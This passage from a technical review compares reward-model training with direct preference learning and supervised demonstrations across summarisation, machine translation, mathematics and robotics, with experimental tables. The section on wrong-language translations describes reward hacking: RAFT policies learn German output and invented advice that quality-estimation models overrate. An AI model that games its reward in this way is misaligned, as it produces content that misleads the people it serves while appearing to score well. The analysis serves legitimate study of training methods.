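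With the reward model, a developer can use all 200 junctions as unlabelled inputs. The policy tries routes from each one, and training reinforces those that score well. Training does the computation needed to turn the map and the two conditions into a correct turn at every junction. It adds no information about the goal, since the map and conditions already determine which routes are good. The data processing inequality limits how much information there is, but it doesn't measure the computation needed to use it.

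The policy must still find correct routes often enough for the reward model to reinforce them. If the exit is 20 junctions away and each junction offers two choices, random turns find the only correct route about once in a million attempts. The developer would have to start training from junctions near the exit or provide some demonstrations.

For summaries, the argument depends on neural networks tending to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to express both. If people judge summaries by fairly simple standards, the reward model can learn them from relatively few examples. The second stage then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct training searches all policies, including many that fit the judged pairs but would be best only for some very complicated reward, so the two routes are no longer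 equivalent.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the two-stage route needs less data. But their experiments compare quality at equal amounts of data, and don't measure how many judgements or demonstrations the two-stage route saves.

Several results support their explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones were no better, so judging these summaries seems fairly simple. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging became as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways.

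In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning, and the reward route gained only about one percentage point over DPO. Coverage could also explain the small gain, because a policy can explore two-word summaries much more thoroughly than long ones. The use of GPT-4o's judgements is unlikely to explain it, since the reward route still improved the DPO policy when GPT-4o judged full-length summaries.

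The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words match a human reference summary in the same order. To predict this score, a reward model has to have learned to predict the reference, and a model that can do that could write the reference itself. Using a reward model brought no improvement over DPO, even though there was room for improvement, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly. This is good evidence that the second stage helps only when the reward is simple enough to learn.

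### Ranking well without writing well

It is tempting to conclude that a policy ranks outputs worse than a separate reward model because it has to learn to write as well as to judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a policy can learn to rank without learning to write. In DPO, the score implied by the policy is

β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

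This score depends on how much an output's probability has risen since the start of training, so it can be high even if the probability is tiny. Every correct output can outscore every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct outputs growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 3, that factor is about 20. A model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct answer could therefore rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be right only about 20 times in a million.

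They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. After training on judged pairs, a Pythia model with one billion parameters ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. It produced no correct routes when it had to write them itself.

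Razin and colleagues argue that these implied scores are usually weaker because they depend on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, where passages with similar meanings tend to be close together. The implied score instead adds up the log-probabilities of individual words. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of its likely alternatives, even though they may mean the same thing as that word.

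In one experiment, models learned to prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing, using four phrasings of each response. The separate reward model and the implied score were both perfect on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the reward model was still perfect, but the implied score was right only about 2% of the time. However, when models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implied scores did as well as separate reward models or better.

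Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a different reason, closer to the maze argument. A reward model only has to judge finished outputs. A policy writes one piece at a time, so it has to know how promising each unfinished output is. In the penalised objective, the value of an unfinished output is

V = β log E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the starting model might finish it. Even a simple reward can lead to complicated values, because they also depend on the starting model's habits.

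In one constructed two-word task, only k of the d features affect the first word's share of the reward. With n judged pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of order (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, the reward model's bound is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. But this advantage relies on a method that searches through all small sets of features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical method, the proven error bound is of order √((k log d)/n), which is too weak to establish an advantage at the sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies.

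Their experiments add some support. Separate reward models ranked outputs better than DPO when judgements were few, in tests with a 774-million-parameter model and between 1,000 and 9,000 judged pairs. But when Shi and colleagues froze most of the reward model, so that it could no longer represent people's preferences well, DPO produced the better policy.

The Hamiltonian experiment weakens one explanation of why policies rank outputs poorly, but it also illustrates why a second stage might be useful. The knowledge a policy uses to rank outputs doesn't automatically improve the outputs it writes. Reward-driven training can use that knowledge to improve them, but here it would have had no correct route to reinforce.

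### Which errors can unlabelled inputs reduce?

The three sources of error that Li and colleagues identified make it possible to ask what additional inputs contribute. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy, π* the best policy and π̂ the one that training finds. The errors are

- ε_r, the largest error in the reward model's score for any input and output;
- ε_x, the largest error, for any policy, from averaging over a limited set of inputs;
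- ε_y, the largest error from averaging over a limited set of outputs for each input.

If there is no KL penalty, training with a reward model satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_x

and training on the judged pairs alone satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y

The factors of two arise because errors can both make the chosen policy look better than it is and make the best policy look worse. The bound for the reward model has no ε_y term because Li and colleagues assume that enough outputs are sampled from the policy to compute the average exactly.

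Extra unlabelled inputs reduce only ε_x. For example, if ε_r were 0.05 and ε_x were 0.10, the bound would be 0.30, and an unlimited supply of inputs would lower it to 0.10. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on artificial problems in which a policy sees an input and chooses one action. In the simple problem, the input is a number between 0 and 1, there are four actions, and training uses 20 judged pairs. They ran this problem both with the same features for the policy and the reward model and with different features. In the neural-network problem, the input is a list of 50 numbers, there are ten actions, and training uses 50 judged pairs. The table gives the average reward lost compared with the best policy, so lower is better.

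| Training method | Simple, same features | Simple, different features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs only (DPO) | 0.087 | 0.487 | 0.435 |
| Reward model, inputs from the judged pairs | 0.069 | 0.283 | 0.323 |
| Reward model, 2 times as many unlabelled inputs | 0.065 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Reward model, 10 times as many unlabelled inputs | 0.065 | 0.269 | 0.186 |

Most of the gain in the simple problem came from trying every action on the inputs that already had judgements. Extra inputs mattered much more in the neural-network problem, where doubling them from 50 to 100 cut the loss by 39%. Increasing them from 100 to 500 reduced the loss only a little further.

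### Why extra inputs helped in only one of the studies

Li and colleagues got a large improvement from 50 additional inputs, while Swamy and colleagues got almost none from more than 100,000. The bound may explain this difference, although neither study measured its terms separately.

In the neural-network problem, ε_x was probably the main obstacle. Fifty points cover very little of a 50-dimensional space, and the policy was a new network with no earlier training to guide its outputs elsewhere. In the simple problem, 20 points cover the line from 0 to 1 fairly well, which would explain why extra inputs helped so little there.

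The summarisation policy was in a similar position to the policy in the simple problem. It was already competent at summarising and had 93,000 posts to train on, so ε_x was probably small. The reward model's own error would then account for more of the remaining loss, and scoring more posts with the same reward model could not reduce that error. The additional posts also weren't new to the policy, because they came from the demonstration set on which it had first learned to summarise. When He, Gu and colleagues used self-training for translation, old inputs likewise brought much smaller gains than new ones.

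A lack of variety in the outputs may also have been a limit. The bound assumes that the policy produces enough different outputs, but Swamy and colleagues sampled their 25 summaries per post only once, before the second stage of training, and with little randomness. If the summaries for each post were nearly identical, ranking them with the reward model would have helped little, and adding more posts would not have fixed that.

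Extra inputs seem to help even when the reward model is inaccurate. With only 50 judged pairs in 50 dimensions, the reward model in the neural-network problem must have made many mistakes, yet the policy still improved. The gain from unlabelled inputs seems to depend more on whether they include cases that the policy cannot yet handle but the reward model can still judge.

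## How much parallel text can a reward model replace in machine translation?

To test directly how much parallel text a reward can replace, researchers can hide the translations of already translated sentences and measure how much of the translations' benefit the reward recovers. In the most closely matched comparison so far, training with a reward achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from roughly a thousand translated sentences. But the model had already learned from a large amount of parallel text, and the reward came from models trained on human ratings and more parallel text.

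### Early tests

In *Sequence Prediction with Unlabeled Data by Reward Function Learning* (2017), Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict the BLEU score of an English translation from only the translation and its German source. For each of 153,326 training sentence pairs, they computed the correct score by comparing the policy's translation of the German sentence with the real one. The network then scored the policy's translations of another 153,326 German sentences, whose real translations were hidden. The table gives BLEU scores when the policy always picks the most probable next word.

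| Reward on the extra German sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No extra sentences | 20.92 |
| Random numbers | 19.44 |
| Learned reward | 21.64 |
| True BLEU, using the hidden translations | 22.10 |

The learned reward achieved 61% of the gain from the true one. It also beat ordinary self-training by 0.7 points with beam search. The human labels are unusually easy to count here, because the reward network learned from the same pairs as the policy and needed no others. But Wu and colleagues used the hidden translations only to calculate rewards, not as demonstrations to train on, so the 61% is not the share of demonstrations that the learned reward replaced.

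*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model trained on human judgements. The method alternates between a "Grow" step, which samples many translations of each source sentence, and several "Improve" steps, which fine-tune the translation model on the samples that score above a rising threshold. In German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 with supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after a second. Human raters preferred every ReST version they saw to the supervised model, but they gave the highest ratings after a single Grow step.

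ReST took its source sentences from the labelled pairs and kept those pairs in the training data. The experiment therefore shows what a reward can add to demonstrations, but not how many of them it can replace.

### Ten thousand sentences against three million pairs

He and colleagues made a much bolder claim about saving data. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, an openly available language model trained mostly on English, and fine-tuned it on 200,000 sentence pairs. These covered translation in both directions between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech. They then tried two ways of improving it:

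- They continued supervised training on up to 3 million more pairs, which software had mined from Wikipedia.
- They ran RAFT on about 10,000 source sentences, with a quality estimation model as the reward and a rule that rejected obviously faulty translations.

The extra pairs did not consistently improve results, whether training updated the whole network or only a small set of added parameters. RAFT raised the average BLEURT score from 58.6 to 69.5.

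The mined pairs gave almost no benefit in any quantity, and He and colleagues suspect that their quality was poor. The ratio of 3 million pairs to 10,000 unlabelled sentences therefore doesn't show that one unlabelled sentence is as useful as 300 translated ones. The experiment doesn't compare RAFT with careful human translations. It also lacks an obvious control, which is to score the 3 million pairs with the same quality estimation model and train on the best 10,000. Without it, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the model's own translations and how much from better filtering.

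Most of the gain came from translation between Czech and Ukrainian, where BLEURT rose by 15.6 points into Czech and 18.8 into Ukrainian. Between English and Ukrainian, it rose by 3.8 points into Ukrainian and 5.2 into English. Since RAFT depends on coverage, the policy must already have been able to write better translations than it usually did.

Another experiment shows how much coverage matters. He et al. reset a 600-million-parameter version of No Language Left Behind (NLLB) to random values and trained it on 80 million sentence pairs. RAFT did not improve this model, but it improved the original NLLB of the same size, and it improved larger versions more. They describe the difference as one of pretraining, but NLLB was itself trained to translate between 200 languages, so part of what the reset model lacked was probably the parallel text in those other languages.

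They also asked professional translators to compare the model's translations from before and after RAFT. The translators judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. The model had started with 2 million pairs across four directions. The study supports the claim that RAFT improves translations, but it provides no evidence about the 3 million mined pairs.

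### Wrong-language translations with high scores

Without the rejection rule, RAFT caused the wrong-language failure mentioned earlier. With the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB on the Ukrainian and Czech data, it lowered the average BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4. English to Ukrainian improved from 70.2 to 72.5, but Ukrainian to Czech fell from 61.5 to 29.7.

He and colleagues traced the failure to a small number of bad translations with very high rewards. One Chinese test phrase means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky". The quality estimation model scored the correct English translation at 2.84. It scored a translation into German, the wrong language, at 4.58, and an English version that added a made-up list of advice about responsible drinking at 5.60.

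RAFT amplifies such mistakes because it trains only on the highest-scoring of eight candidates. A German sentence that scores highest can displace seven correct English ones, making the policy slightly more likely to write German in the next round. During training, wrong-language and wrong-length translations remained rare for a long time and then increased sharply. The reward rose throughout, an example of overoptimisation.

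A simple rule fixed this. The reward becomes minus infinity if a language detector finds the wrong language or if the translation is unusually long or short for its source. RAFT then never selects that candidate when an acceptable one is available. With the rule, the average BLEURT score rose by more than six points to 65.9, whereas plain RAFT had lowered it by 18. The results were similar on chrF, a version of chrF++ that omits the word comparisons and has no learned parts. The chrF score fell from 39.5 to 20.7 with plain RAFT and rose to 49.8 with the rule.

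The rule adds information that the reward model lacked. Some of that information comes from parallel text, because He et al. used their sentence pairs to set the acceptable lengths. The rule also can't detect an invented statement of normal length in the right language. With a third quality estimation model, NLLB's score on English, German and Chinese fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rule and to 60.5 with it. Language detectors are also unreliable for the rarest languages, where a substitute for parallel text would be most valuable.

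### The same sentences with and without translations

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, ran the comparison missing from the earlier work by training the 600-million-parameter NLLB with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO for each of 13 languages. Their data were about 1,000 English sentences with professional-quality translations from FLORES-200, a standard translation benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning used the sentence pairs, while GRPO used only the English sentences and sampled 12 translations of each.

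The reward was the average of two scores, one from LaBSE and one from COMET-Kiwi, a quality estimation model. LaBSE represents sentences from many languages in a common space, and its score measures how close the translation is in meaning to the source. The table gives the gains in chrF++ on 1,012 other sentences from the same benchmark.

| Language | Starting score | Supervised, one epoch | Supervised, three epochs | GRPO |
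|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 52.69 | +1.10 | +2.48 | +2.93 |
| Swahili | 60.33 | +1.18 | +2.70 | +1.88 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | +1.43 | +2.85 | +3.01 |
| Turkish | 56.49 | +0.68 | +1.80 | +0.95 |
| Japanese | 29.31 | +0.96 | +1.46 | +0.86 |
| Traditional Chinese | 16.60 | +3.74 | +5.67 | +5.07 |
| Simplified Chinese | 24.59 | +2.29 | +2.88 | +2.28 |
| Yoruba | 24.28 | +1.28 | +1.56 | +0.97 |
| Arabic | 54.72 | +0.41 | +1.27 | +0.10 |
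| Belarusian | 41.75 | +0.10 | +0.43 | +0.55 |
| Bengali | 49.84 | +1.07 | +2.15 | +1.99 |
| Czech | 55.13 | +0.17 | +1.08 | +0.57 |
| Polish | 48.31 | +0.27 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Average | | +1.13 | +2.08 | +1.67 |

GRPO made three passes, or epochs, through the training sentences, so three epochs of supervised training are the fairer comparison. On average, GRPO achieved 80% of the gain from supervised training without using any reference translations, and it did better than supervised training in Basque, Tibetan and Belarusian. It did better than a single epoch of supervised training in nine of the 13 languages.

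The 80% figure may be too high. In a fuller set of results for the same model, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues list lower starting scores for most languages and an average GRPO gain of only 1.44 points. They don't explain the difference. Basque, the clearest success for GRPO in the table, gains 2.44 points in the fuller results, about the same as with three epochs of supervised training. It gains only 0.94 points when the source sentences are in Spanish instead of English.

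Arabic is the clearest failure. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that the model was already strong in Arabic and that COMET-Kiwi is poor at judging Arabic word forms. Neither explanation fits their other results very well. Swahili started with a higher score than Arabic and still gained 1.88 points. Before training, they also tested the reward on six versions of each translation, ranging from correct to nonsense, and its scores followed quality more closely in Arabic than in any other language. But that test used deliberately damaged sentences, so the reward may still have missed the finer differences among the policy's 12 candidates.

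They conclude that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest, which would make the method most useful where parallel text is scarcest. Traditional Chinese fits this pattern, but the other languages don't. With Traditional Chinese left out, they report a rank correlation of +0.67 between starting score and gain for the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model, meaning that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. This doesn't support their conclusion, but it isn't strong evidence for the opposite either, because scores in different scripts are hard to compare.

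Traditional Chinese is also a special case because NLLB often confuses it with Simplified Chinese. Some of the large improvement with either method may come from learning which characters to use.

### How the gain depends on the number of sentences

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets in two languages. The table gives the gains in chrF++ over the starting scores, which were 47.64 in Basque and 14.12 in Traditional Chinese.

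| Training sentences | Basque, supervised | Basque, GRPO | Traditional Chinese, supervised | Traditional Chinese, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| 250 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 500 | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.68 | +0.69 |
| 1,000 | +1.10 | +1.35 | +2.74 | +2.67 |

With fewer than 500 sentences, neither method produced a statistically significant gain. With 500 or more, training on English sentences with a reward helped about as much as training on the same number with translations. At 1,000 sentences, GRPO was significantly better in Basque, but the difference in Chinese was not significant.

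The supervised gain in Basque at 1,000 sentences, 1.10 points, matches the one-epoch gain in the main experiment, so these runs probably lasted one epoch. If so, training for more epochs would have favoured the translations. The table also stops at 1,000 sentences, and the comparison could be quite different with 100,000 good sentence pairs, because new translations keep adding words and phrases, while the reward can only select from what the model already writes.

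Another experiment hints at such a limit. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 10,000 English news sentences and tested it on the same benchmark. The average gain was 1.41 points, compared with 1.44 when they trained on about 1,000 benchmark sentences. Using about ten times as many inputs did not increase the gain, although the news sentences were also less like the test sentences.

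On a separate news test, the model trained with GRPO on the 10,000 untranslated news sentences gained 1.08 points on average, and the model given three epochs of supervised training on the roughly 1,000 benchmark pairs gained 1.05. GRPO did better in four languages, including Tibetan, where it gained 3.39 points compared with 1.47 for supervised training. Supervised training did better in the other nine. Here, 10,000 untranslated sentences roughly similar to the test text replaced about 1,000 translated sentences of a different kind.

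Without early stopping, the longer training also caused the Tibetan score to fall below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the 12 candidates eventually received almost identical rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so tiny differences then caused large changes in the policy. The reported gains come from the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training.

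### A model that judges its own translations

All these rewards came from separate models trained on labelled data. In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had the translation model score its own output instead. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model without instruction training, and used 13,130 untranslated sentences, half in English and half in Chinese. The model wrote 16 translations of each sentence and scored each from 0 to 100. They used GRPO to train it on those scores, with an additional reward for using the required answer format. They instructed the model to give zero for the wrong language or irrelevant content, which are much the same faults that He and colleagues' rule catches.

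Yang and colleagues measured quality with large versions of COMET-Kiwi and XCOMET, a newer member of the COMET family that uses reference translations. The table shows their results averaged over three test sets.

| Source of the reward | Chinese to English, COMET-Kiwi | Chinese to English, XCOMET | English to Chinese, COMET-Kiwi | English to Chinese, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
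| Frozen copy of the starting model | 81.7 | 91.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| The model being trained | 82.1 | 92.6 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 83.4 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| The model being trained, plus COMET | 83.3 | 92.7 | 83.6 | 90.8 |

Self-judging did better than a frozen judge of the same size, so the model may have become a better judge as it learned to translate. In a small human evaluation, two bilingual annotators rated 200 translations in each direction. They gave the self-trained model 85.7 out of 100 for translation into Chinese and 91.1 for translation into English, compared with 82.9 and 89.7 for the developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

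The starting scores exaggerate how much the model had to learn. When Yang and colleagues put a single example translation into the untrained model's prompt, its XCOMET score rose to 89.4 into English and 84.4 into Chinese. That one example produced three-quarters of the gain from self-judging in one direction and about half in the other. Further examples added little, so the reward contributed something that a handful of demonstrations could not.

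The number of demonstrations the reward model replaced is unknown, because the main comparisons don't include supervised fine-tuning on the sentence pairs that the 13,130 sentences came from.

Adding COMET to the self-assigned reward raised the COMET-Kiwi score by about one point in both directions. The XCOMET score rose by 0.8 points for translation into Chinese and hardly at all for translation into English. But COMET requires human reference translations, which the basic method had discarded. It is also unclear whether self-judging adds anything to COMET, because the scores that Yang and colleagues list for training on COMET alone are identical to those they list for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is presumably a copying error.

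They also tried Gujarati and Kazakh, with 3,000 sentences per language. XCOMET rose from 10 to 59 for translation from English into Kazakh, but only from 22 to 29 for English into Gujarati. The model could apparently draw on much more knowledge of Kazakh than of Gujarati, and self-judging could not supply the missing knowledge.

### Counting the hidden labels

Fine-tuning on untranslated text uses no new demonstrations, but most of these systems had already learned from many. The table shows where the human knowledge came from.

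| Experiment | Parallel text behind the starting policy | Labels behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 153,326 pairs | The same pairs |
| He and colleagues, with LLaMA | 200,000 or 2 million pairs | Human ratings, number not reported |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | NLLB's training in 200 languages | Human ratings and large parallel collections |
| Yang and colleagues, self-judging | None added after pretraining | None added after pretraining |
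| Yang and colleagues, with COMET | None added after pretraining | Human ratings and reference translations |

In the Ukrainian and Czech experiment, He and colleagues used 200,000 sentence pairs, an unknown number of human ratings and 10,000 unlabelled sentences. They also needed reference translations to choose the best checkpoint. The unlabelled sentences improved a system that could not have been built without the labelled data.

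Once someone has trained a quality estimation model, other teams can use it without collecting more ratings. If a model took 500,000 ratings to train (an invented number) and 50 projects used it, each project's share would be 10,000. A team that only wants to know what new data it must pay for can ignore the existing ratings. But anyone claiming that rewards need less human knowledge than demonstrations has to count all 500,000.

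The distinction matters most for languages in which nobody has rated translations. In the six-version test by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, COMET-Kiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with translation quality in Tibetan, but above 0.8 in every other language. LaBSE, which was trained on parallel text, reached 0.89 in Tibetan and so provided almost all of the useful reward there. A language with neither ratings nor parallel text would have no such reward.

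Self-judging has the fewest hidden labels, though probably not zero. General language models train on web text that contains some translations, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many were in Qwen2.5-7B's training data.

### When the reward and the metric share their training data

A reward model and an evaluation metric can make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same ratings. He et al. acknowledge this problem. Most open quality estimation models and metrics were trained on human evaluations from WMT, an annual translation competition. According to Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, the developers of BLEURT, He et al.'s main metric, tuned it on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019.

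Shu and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% in all four language pairs they tried, while BLEU scores fell. Human judges still found that the new translations tended to convey more of the source's meaning. When metrics disagree, there is therefore reason to ask people, since either metric could be wrong.

In Yang and colleagues' results, which model scores higher depends on the metric. The model trained on COMET-Kiwi beat the self-judging model in all six comparisons that used the larger COMET-Kiwi, and lost all six that used XCOMET. Yang and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two metrics, which puts the model trained on COMET-Kiwi ahead. That lead may exist only because its reward resembles the larger COMET-Kiwi.

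He and colleagues also report chrF, a metric that doesn't depend on human ratings. In the experiment with 10,000 sentences, chrF rose from 38.2 to 49.0, so the large BLEURT gain is unlikely to be an artefact. With a different quality estimation model and no rejection rule, however, BLEURT rose by 2.9 points while chrF fell by 0.9.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues relied mainly on chrF++, which is also independent of their reward, and added a small human study with one annotator per language and about 50 sentences each. The Traditional Chinese annotator preferred the GRPO translation in 68% of cases and the original model's in 8%. The two were tied in Turkish, and the Polish and Bengali annotators chose the original model's translation slightly but not significantly more often, even though Bengali had gained almost two chrF++ points. Only Traditional Chinese, Tibetan and Basque gained clearly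 more than Bengali from GRPO, so for most of the 13 languages the improvement may be too small for readers to notice.

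## How far does the saving carry over to other tasks, and which demonstrations are still needed?

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace a learned reward model. In experiments on these tasks, models often learned more from their own solutions than from solutions by people or stronger models. But this holds only for problems the model can already solve some of the time, so the demonstrations still needed are largely those for problems it can't yet solve.

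### Self-written solutions against human ones

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 language models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Their method resembles RAFT with a checker as the reward, except that each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and training used at most ten correct solutions per problem.

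The smaller model gained 5.9 points on the MATH test problems and the larger one 6.3. Both gained less from human-written solutions.

This comparison favoured the self-written solutions, because there could be ten per problem but only one human solution. Singh and colleagues then compared one self-written solution with one human solution per problem, on about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. The self-written solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suspect they are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

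The matched test left out the roughly one-third of problems for which the model had found no correct solution. Human solutions might have been most useful on these problems. The method also relied on people for the final answers, the program tests and a few worked examples for the prompt. It did reduce the need for full human solutions, and a single round with only 1,000 MATH problems brought a significant gain.

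### What the eight-fold saving measures

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) report a larger saving in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, but the demonstrations saved were written by models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on them. The test error was roughly proportional to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by only about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

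A fine-tuned model then attempted each problem 100 times, and up to four correct solutions per problem were kept. Training on these was as effective as doubling the number of problems with solutions from the stronger models. Training on even one self-written solution per problem beat training on the stronger models' solution by more than a percentage point.

Adding more self-written solutions to the same problems stopped helping after a point, and on GSM8K it eventually made the model worse. The checker tested only final answers, so it accepted solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into correct solutions and trained a model on the result, it performed worse than the model that had written the solutions.

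Wrong attempts helped to correct this, but only when training identified where they went wrong. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones and applying DPO brought no improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The version that worked had three steps:

1. Sample several wrong solutions to each problem.
2. Continue each one from every intermediate step, and measure how often the continuations reach the right answer.
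3. Cut the solution off at the first step with the lowest success rate, and use DPO to prefer a correct solution to this shortened one.

Suppose continuations succeed 60% of the time after the first step, 55% after the second and never after the third. The third step is then the mistake, and training no longer penalises the steps after it.

This matched supervised fine-tuning on eight times as much model-written data. By the formulas above, eight times the data would cut the error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The saving is large partly because adding demonstrations of this kind reduced the error so little.

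### Learning what success looks like from a few robot demonstrations

Robotics gives a more direct measure of how many demonstrations a learned reward can save. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used recordings of a simulated robot arm doing four tasks, such as stacking and inserting objects. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes, of which 161 to 298 successful ones served as demonstrations. The other episodes contained camera images and the arm's movements, but not whether the arm had succeeded. They therefore included outputs (the movements) as well as inputs, unlike untranslated sentences.

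A reward model learned to distinguish moments in the demonstrations from moments in the other episodes, then scored every moment in the collection. The policy learned to imitate a recorded movement only if that movement was predicted to earn more reward than the one the policy would have chosen.

One difficulty is that many unlabelled episodes were successful, and a simple classifier would learn to mark them as failures. Żołna and colleagues corrected for this by treating the unlabelled set as a mixture. If a share η of it consists of successes, and ℓ is the loss for calling a moment a failure, then

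(1 − η) · E_failures[ℓ] = E_unlabelled[ℓ] − η · E_demonstrations[ℓ]

The right-hand side requires no labelled failures, although a developer has to guess η. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout.

The reward-trained policy earned 20 to 100% more reward than policies trained by plain imitation. On a second set of simulated control tasks, plain imitation did worse than the reward-trained policy even when Żołna and colleagues gave it every successful episode, about ten times as many demonstrations. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) found that imitation reached only a third to two-thirds of the score possible with the true rewards on the arm tasks, and that even imperfect reward models produced useful policies.

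A few demonstrations were enough because they only had to show what success looked like. The unlabelled recordings provided the coverage, since they already contained well over a thousand successful episodes per task. A robot with recordings of only failures would have had much less to imitate.

### Fewer judgements, but not fewer demonstrations

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tried to use fewer preference judgements, which can cost $10 to $30 each by the estimates they cite. They used 611 judged pairs, 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, and 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a collection of conversations for supervised fine-tuning.

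The SSPO method scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy. It uses the judged pairs to find the threshold that best separates the scores of preferred and rejected responses. It then gives single responses the pseudo-label "good" if they score above the threshold and "bad" if they score below it. Training begins mostly with the judged pairs and gradually gives more weight to the pseudo-labels.

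The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. KTO is related to DPO but learns from single responses marked good or bad. SSRM and SPA, like SSPO, use a model to create extra preference labels.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
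| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

With Mistral, SSPO did much better on 611 pairs than any other method did on ten times as many. With Llama 3, it beat the other methods only when it had the larger set. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, Mistral scored 7.7 with both SSPO and SPA on 611 pairs, so the advantage depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

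Because UltraChat's responses are demonstrations, SSPO shows that a developer who already has many demonstrations may need far fewer judgements, whereas judgements usually reduce the need for demonstrations. Methods such as DPO learned only from the judged pairs, so some of SSPO's lead over them may come from training on more text.

### When the samples contain nothing to learn from

All these methods depend on coverage. If the policy produces a good output with probability p, the chance that k samples include at least one is

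1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the policy's chance of solving one problem on a single attempt, p, is 0.02, and it makes eight attempts per visit to that problem. The chance of at least one success per visit is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, which is enough to start learning over repeated visits. If training raises p to 0.05, that chance rises to 34%, so early successes make later ones more frequent.

For a second problem, p is 0.0001 and the policy makes 16 attempts. The chance of at least one success is now about 0.16%, or one visit in 625. On the other visits, there is no correct solution to imitate and every GRPO advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem, even if the checker would immediately recognise a correct answer. Fixing this with extra sampling would take a lot of compute, since an even chance of at least one success requires about 6,900 attempts.

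A learned reward model would still rank the 16 failures, which helps if the top-ranked one is closer to a good answer. This is one reason to give credit for partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model began with about a 0.5% chance of producing the desired output. Training failed when only complete success earned a reward, but accurate partial credit raised the success rate to nearly 50%. Partial credit requires a way to identify correct steps, so the developer has to supply more knowledge than the final answer.

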